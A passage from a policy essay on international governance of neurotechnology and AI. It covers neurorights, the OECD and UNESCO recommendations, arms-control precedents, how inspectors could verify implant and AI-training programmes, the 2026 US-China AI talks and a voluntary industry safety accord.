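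International bodies have mostly preferred to interpret existing rights. The Human Rights Council's 2025 resolution takes this approach, though it also notes that neurotechnologies may lack adequate regulation. *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights and the Responsible Use* (Ligthart and Istace, 2025) likewise aims to help states meet their existing obligations. The Council of Europe, which set up the European Court of Human Rights, is still examining whether existing rights are sufficient. Its *Assessing the relevance and sufficiency of the existing human rights framework* lists a workshop called "Do We Need New Rights?" and an October 2025 report by Andorno.

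How much new neurorights would add probably depends on who needs protecting. A clear rule already covers a patient or soldier who receives an implant without consent, so a new right would add little. Someone whose headset lets a company guess their mood has a weaker claim under existing rules, so more specific protection could help. New rights would do least about the rivalry between states, because a treaty on neurorights would bind only the governments that chose to join it. A state that has not accepted the existing rule on experiments has no obvious reason to accept a stricter one.

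### What the OECD agreed in 2019

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology in December 2019. The Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology is mainly about health. Its nine principles include assessing safety, protecting personal brain data, strengthening oversight bodies, and anticipating unintended use and misuse.

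The Recommendation is not binding, and its ability to restrain rivalry is limited because China is not an OECD member. It could even strengthen the complaint that democracies put themselves at a disadvantage. But its principles leave governments a great deal of freedom, and nothing in them would have stopped an American company from running the trials that Chinese companies ran. The Recommendation has still had some influence, since UNIDIR names it as one of the sources of Chile's approach.

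### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership, including China. Its 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November 2025. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that more than 8,000 people contributed to the consultations and that the neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the legal scholar Nita Farahany led the expert group that drafted the text. The work took two years and included intense negotiations between member states, according to *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a guide that the UK National Commission for UNESCO produced with its Canadian and German counterparts.

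The Recommendation goes further on coercion than most national law. The three commissions' guide summarises its main provisions:

- Employers should use neurotechnology only with workers' active consent, and workers should be able to withdraw at any time.
- Governments should make sure that nobody uses it for social control, to enforce political conformity or for unlawful surveillance of mental states.
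- Schools should not use it to improve the performance of healthy children.
- The protections for neural data should also cover other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements and heart rate.

A government that followed this would have to stop a railway from ordering its drivers to wear monitoring caps. It would also have to go beyond the EU's AI Act, which allows emotion detection at work for safety reasons without requiring the worker's consent.

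The Recommendation would restrict enhancement but not ban it altogether. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, it advises governments to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, and any enhancement that undermines dignity, identity or equal opportunity. Governments should then decide which other uses are acceptable, which need strict conditions and which should be prohibited. Two governments could follow this advice sincerely and still set very different limits.

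The ban on pressure would matter a great deal in an army, where a request from a superior is hard to refuse. It is hard to reconcile with the French ethics committee's view that commanders may sometimes override a soldier's consent. However, it is unclear how far the Recommendation applies to the armed forces. The national commissions list the peaceful use of neurotechnology among its aims, and in a March 2026 notice they mention military and security uses among the technology's risks, but neither statement is a rule that a soldier could cite when refusing an implant.

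The commissions' guide describes the Recommendation as prohibiting coercion, which is misleading because it is not binding. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) calls it guidance that can form the basis of national policies. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit each recommendation to their national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done, but a government can meet both duties without changing any law. The more realistic hope is that legislators will borrow from it. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

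In July 2025, four months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, the United States announced that it would leave the organization at the end of December 2026. The Recommendation never set binding limits on American laboratories, so leaving will not remove any. But the United States will no longer have to report on its progress, and it will lose its vote when members revise the text. UNESCO will also lose about 8% of its budget, which could reduce the help it offers countries that want to put the principles into law.

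China will keep its vote, while American officials who want their country to lead in BCIs so that it can shape the ethical norms will have less say in the one forum where nearly every government has agreed on such norms. The absence may not last, since the United States has left twice before and returned both times, most recently in 2023.

### Whether "dual-use" is the right category

Many rules on sensitive technology, including export controls, depend on whether its use is civilian or military. *The Limits of Dual Use* argues that this distinction misses many of the possible harms of brain research. For example, a government could use brain stimulation to change its citizens' political attitudes, or police could scan a suspect's brain for signs of lying, and neither use would be military. The article therefore proposes that regulators identify specific harmful political, security, intelligence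 and military uses.

One of its examples is the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. The EU fund that paid for it required an "exclusive focus on civil applications", and applicants had to fill in an ethics checklist. These rules covered the uses the scientists intended, but could not control how a police force or an army might later use their published results. A police lie-detection project could presumably also have passed as civilian.

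Harmful and beneficial uses often come from the same research, as the article's cases show. Researchers first used near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen in the brain through a helmet, for medical purposes. By 2006 a team funded by DARPA and other US agencies was suggesting it for detecting deception. DARPA also paid for implants that let injured soldiers move artificial limbs, and the same implants could in theory let a healthy soldier control distant robots. Stopping the work on robots at the laboratory stage would also have stopped the work on artificial limbs. Gielas reports a similar objection that a worldwide ban on military BCIs could delay treatments for people with neurological disorders.

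This reply is a good argument against banning research, but a much weaker one against rules about use. A country can forbid police to scan suspects for lies and still let hospitals use the scanner. The Chemical Weapons Convention already treats fentanyl this way, and the EU's AI Act bans emotion detection in offices but allows it in medicine. A rule that named the harmful uses could also cover the electrical stimulator that the weapons conventions miss, because it would depend on what someone did to a prisoner's brain, not on whether they used a chemical.

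Rules about use depend on somebody noticing the use. Workers know when their employer makes them wear a headset, and they can complain. A soldier in a classified programme may have nobody to tell, and a foreign government would struggle to find out. Such rules would therefore probably work best for political, police and workplace uses at home, and worst for the secret military uses that rivals fear most.

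## Whether rivals would accept and keep further limits

Most proposals for further limits on brain technology and AI take one of five forms. They differ most in what a government would lose if it followed the limits and its rival did not.

| Proposal | Some supporters | What it would forbid | Cost of keeping it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named uses | Scholars of law and neurotechnology | Using a device in a particular way | Any military edge from that use |
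| Voluntary military principles | NATO members, UNIDIR | Little outright | Small, since each army interprets them |
| Openness about research | UNIDIR | Keeping some military projects secret | Rivals learn methods and weaknesses |
| Shared technical standards | China, in international bodies | Nothing, though buyers may avoid products that don't comply | Redesigning products |
| Export controls | The US and China; UNIDIR for brain technology | Selling listed technology abroad | Sales lost to foreign suppliers |

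A government can adopt a limit without waiting for other countries if the limit does little to hold it back. Requiring consent and ethics review, for example, seems to delay a country's implant trials only slightly. Military uses are harder to limit, because an army that gives up a useful weapon could lose a battle.

### Banning a use before it works

A ban on specific uses would leave the devices legal. It might forbid a gun that fires in response to a signal from a soldier's brain implant before the soldier is aware of the target, but allow the same implant to move a wheelchair. An army that obeyed the ban would react slightly more slowly than one that cheated.

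The closest precedent is a 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed to it before such lasers were in wide use, although a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising one. The United States, China and Russia have all joined. Lasers remain legal for measuring distance and guiding bombs. The protocol has no inspectors, but doctors can at least recognise a laser injury, whereas they couldn't tell from a bullet wound whether the shot was fired on a subconscious signal.

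Governments give up least when they ban something that barely works. UNIDIR argues on similar grounds that governments have a rare chance to act before neurotechnology becomes common and investors start to compete. Banning one military use would also be much less likely than broad neurorights like Chile's to hold back useful medicine.

### Principles and openness

NATO adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024. According to the public summary, NATO members commit to principles of responsible use. These are political promises, and NATO does not inspect its members' laboratories. China and Russia are not members and have made no promises in return.

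It has been difficult to keep both rivals in wider agreements on military AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed a declaration that the United States launched in 2023, but China has not. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. If the two governments won't endorse principles that carry no penalties, they are unlikely to accept inspections soon.

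For brain technology, the most detailed proposals come from a conference that UNIDIR held in Geneva in November 2025, with 17 speakers and more than 600 participants. UNIDIR drew four recommendations from it:

- Bring scientists into disarmament talks early, and monitor new research systematically.
- Build on the UN Human Rights Council's work, perhaps with similar guidelines for military neurotechnology.
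- Use existing disarmament forums to check which treaties cover the technology, and encourage states to report relevant military research voluntarily.
- Help smaller and poorer countries take part.

None of these measures would forbid anything. Voluntary reporting would require the most from an army, and it has a discouraging precedent. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in the 1980s to exchange yearly reports on their research, and the Soviet Union took part while hiding its weapons programme. Honest reports could still reassure a rival about work that is mostly medical, but they would also show the rival which methods were promising.

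The conference summary also records arguments on both sides about whether the technology would make war more or less harmful. A headset that detects danger early might let a soldier take cover or identify a target more accurately. But armies with precise weapons may attack more often, so total harm could rise even if each strike harms fewer people. A BCI might help an operator keep control of a fast-moving drone swarm, or it might turn a passing thought into an order. Governments that disagree about these effects will struggle to agree on a ban.

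UNIDIR also suggests that governments treat neural data as a strategic asset, set strict rules on sending it abroad, and control exports of BCIs. Those measures might protect soldiers from foreign spies, but they would also make it harder for scientists in rival countries to see each other's work.

### Who writes the technical standards

China has put more effort into BCI standards than into limits on military use. Its national standards body runs the secretariat of the subcommittee on BCIs that ISO and IEC, the two main global standards organisations, set up in 2022. The subcommittee's early work includes a shared vocabulary.

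Running the secretariat gives China influence over the agenda and the drafts, but members from other countries also vote. The standards are voluntary unless a government or a buyer requires them. A company whose products already use the agreed data format avoids the redesign costs that a competitor may face.

Technical standards can support ethical rules. For example, a regulator could check software changes to implants more easily if every implant recorded them in the same format. But standards for vocabulary and data formats don't affect how anyone treats volunteers, so American officials who worry about Chinese influence in these standards bodies have a stronger commercial than ethical reason to take part.

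### Export controls

Export controls mainly limit what a rival can do. A country that stops selling implants abroad can continue any experiment at home, so the controls don't protect its own volunteers.

In October 2021, the US Commerce Department asked for public comments on whether to control BCI exports, including whether the technology could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. It has still not issued a final rule. Controls would be easiest to justify for specialised implants that only a few firms can make. They would be much less effective for headsets that anyone can buy. UNIDIR suggests also controlling high-resolution sensors and AI models trained on neural data, and tracking devices after sale.

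China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers AI technology such as models, agents and computing clusters, not brain implants, though a brain-signal decoder that used a listed technique might need a licence. It exempts technology that is already public, so it would not apply to Chinese models that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

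Controls on advanced chips, such as America's, can delay a rival, but their main drawback is that they also give it a reason to stop depending on foreign suppliers. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Trump's remark that if America won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

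### What an inspector could see

A government is more likely to accept a limit with serious drawbacks if it can catch a rival that cheats. Inspectors would look for very different things in brain research and in AI.

| | Implant programme | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Operating theatres like any others | Huge data centres, visible from space |
| Supplies | Electrodes, sealed casings, research monkeys | Advanced chips, electricity |
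| People | Volunteers with scars and metal that shows on scans | Engineers, but no surgical patients |
| Records | Ethics approvals, surgical notes, animal studies | Logs of what the chips computed |
| Hardest to establish | Whether the aim is treatment or enhancement | Whether chips are training a model or serving customers |

An implant leaves physical evidence in a person. Inspectors with access to a military hospital could scan soldiers, read surgical notes and ask volunteers privately whether they had been free to refuse. They could also compare the number of electrodes a factory had made with the number surgeons had used and require an explanation for any that were missing, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

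A secret programme could be hard to detect because it could be small. Neuracle's trials involved only 36 people, and one military hospital could probably operate on that many over a few years. An army could also make a few dozen devices in its own workshop. Even an inspector who found an implant might not know what it was for, since an injured soldier and a healthy one could have the same model.

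Chinese officials would learn more from trade records about American research on monkeys than American officials would learn about China's. International trade in monkeys requires permits, so imports are documented. The United States has relied heavily on imported monkeys, but China had nearly 300,000 of its own by Kosal and Putney's count and could expand its research without importing any.

AI training is easier to spot from a distance because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. It is harder to determine what happens inside them. The economist Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a company uses the same kind of chips to serve customers, build stronger models and research safety. An inspector who counted every chip would still not know how many the company used for each purpose.

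In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers were keeping to limits on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would then describe how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see if the results matched the records. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, and companies would have to trust the inspectors with valuable secrets.

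Software changes are difficult to check in both fields because they leave the equipment looking the same. Engineers could update the decoder in a medical implant so that it controlled a drone instead of a cursor. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved program and compare it on their next visit, but recalibrating the decoder for its user also changes the fingerprint, so they could not tell from a mismatch whether the change mattered. The developer could also restore the approved version before the inspectors arrived.

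Worn devices also leave little of the other evidence, since they need no surgeons, implant factories or monkeys. UNIDIR notes that people can already steer a drone or a four-legged robot with a commercial headset. It expects the first realistic military uses to be in rehabilitation, recruitment and training. These uses are among the hardest to verify because they mostly take place where outsiders can't see them.

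### Whether enemies keep their agreements

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned it but had no inspectors. This supports the argument that limits bind only scrupulous states. Cheating is also harder for a democracy, because its journalists, courts and legislators may expose it. A treaty can therefore restrain one signatory much more than another.

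Their opponents can point to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries were still enemies, so instead of relying on trust, each let the other's inspectors watch missiles being destroyed and monitor a missile factory from outside. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

The missile treaty also shows how such agreements fail. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that China had never joined and had built many such missiles. Two rivals give up more by keeping an agreement when a third can ignore it.

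The missile treaty is a poor model for headsets or software because missiles are large objects that inspectors can count. It is somewhat more relevant to implants and data centres. President Nixon's decision to give up America's biological weapons in 1969 may be a better precedent for brain research. He made it before any treaty required it, partly because his advisers thought the weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal. A government that doubted the military value of brain-controlled weapons could likewise give them up without inspecting anyone. It would need more confidence in inspections if it thought a secret programme could win a war.

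### The 2026 talks on AI

The United States and China have been testing whether they can agree on anything about AI. They had one earlier success in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before. Neither country gave up much, since no government openly supports letting AI make that decision.

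The new talks began as part of trade negotiations. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI at a recent round of economic talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi was visiting Washington that week, and by the end of the visit both governments had made two modest written commitments. They would continue the dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The wording in *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, closely matches that of the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

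The two governments did not even agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". If they describe such a simple point differently, they could easily disagree later about an unwritten promise on weapons.

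Trump also ruled out slowing AI development, the kind of limit that would set the United States back most. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He opposed sharing technology too, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He put the American lead at a year or more, far longer than the three months Raschka calculated for publicly available models, though Trump may have been counting unreleased ones.

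Bessent was more ambitious in a November speech, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This would be useful and require fairly little sacrifice, since a company can explain how it tests for dangerous abilities without revealing how to build them.

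Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when they would apply. Bessent gave a more specific account on television. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second statement is much weaker, because it might allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

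China's account was broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that the military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

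In Shenzhen, the leaders published a declaration with President Putin of Russia, repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreeing to talk about reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) dismisses three-way nuclear negotiations as unfair and unrealistic for now because China has far fewer weapons than the other two countries. A country that is behind may fear that a limit would keep it behind, while Trump fears that a limit on AI would make America lose its lead, so an agreement to slow down would have to satisfy both.

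*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the two leaders met. Both governments kept talking anyway, so competition does not rule out agreement on warnings and contacts. Neither has yet accepted a limit that would slow its research, or one that the other could check.

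### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Four days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. No foreign government or company signed it, so it is not an international agreement.

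Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

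The signatories add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they do not name a common auditor or testing method. They also set no penalties and promise nothing about speed, although Republic World reports that company leaders had suggested slowing down. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that at the signing Trump described a race with China in which "you're probably not going to have a second place".

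Gan built the accord into a model of three competing AI companies. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to research that makes its models more capable. More of this research raises both the chance of winning a commercial prize and the risk of a disaster that would wipe out all three. In the main example, the companies devote half their computing power to it and face a 75% chance of disaster. The accord doesn't change their reasons to race. Even if audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would race harder and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

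The model also gives a rough estimate of how much one company can reduce the risk alone. If one company almost stops capability research, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three almost stop, the risk falls to 6%. Restraint by one company therefore helps, because its rivals also slow down a little, but it reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as the common rule.

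These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a group of forecasters. If the starting risk were 25%, the common rule would cut it to about 4%. The rule is also extreme, since it leaves 0.06% of computing power for making models more capable. A milder rule that allowed 10% would reduce the risk only from 75% to 52%.

Companies in the model would also slow down if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that in reality companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. A government that wants to stay ahead of those rivals would therefore resist immediate publication. Congress could turn the accord into law, or even limit the speed of every American company, but it could not bind Chinese companies. That would require an agreement with Beijing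 and a way to find out how those companies were using their chips.
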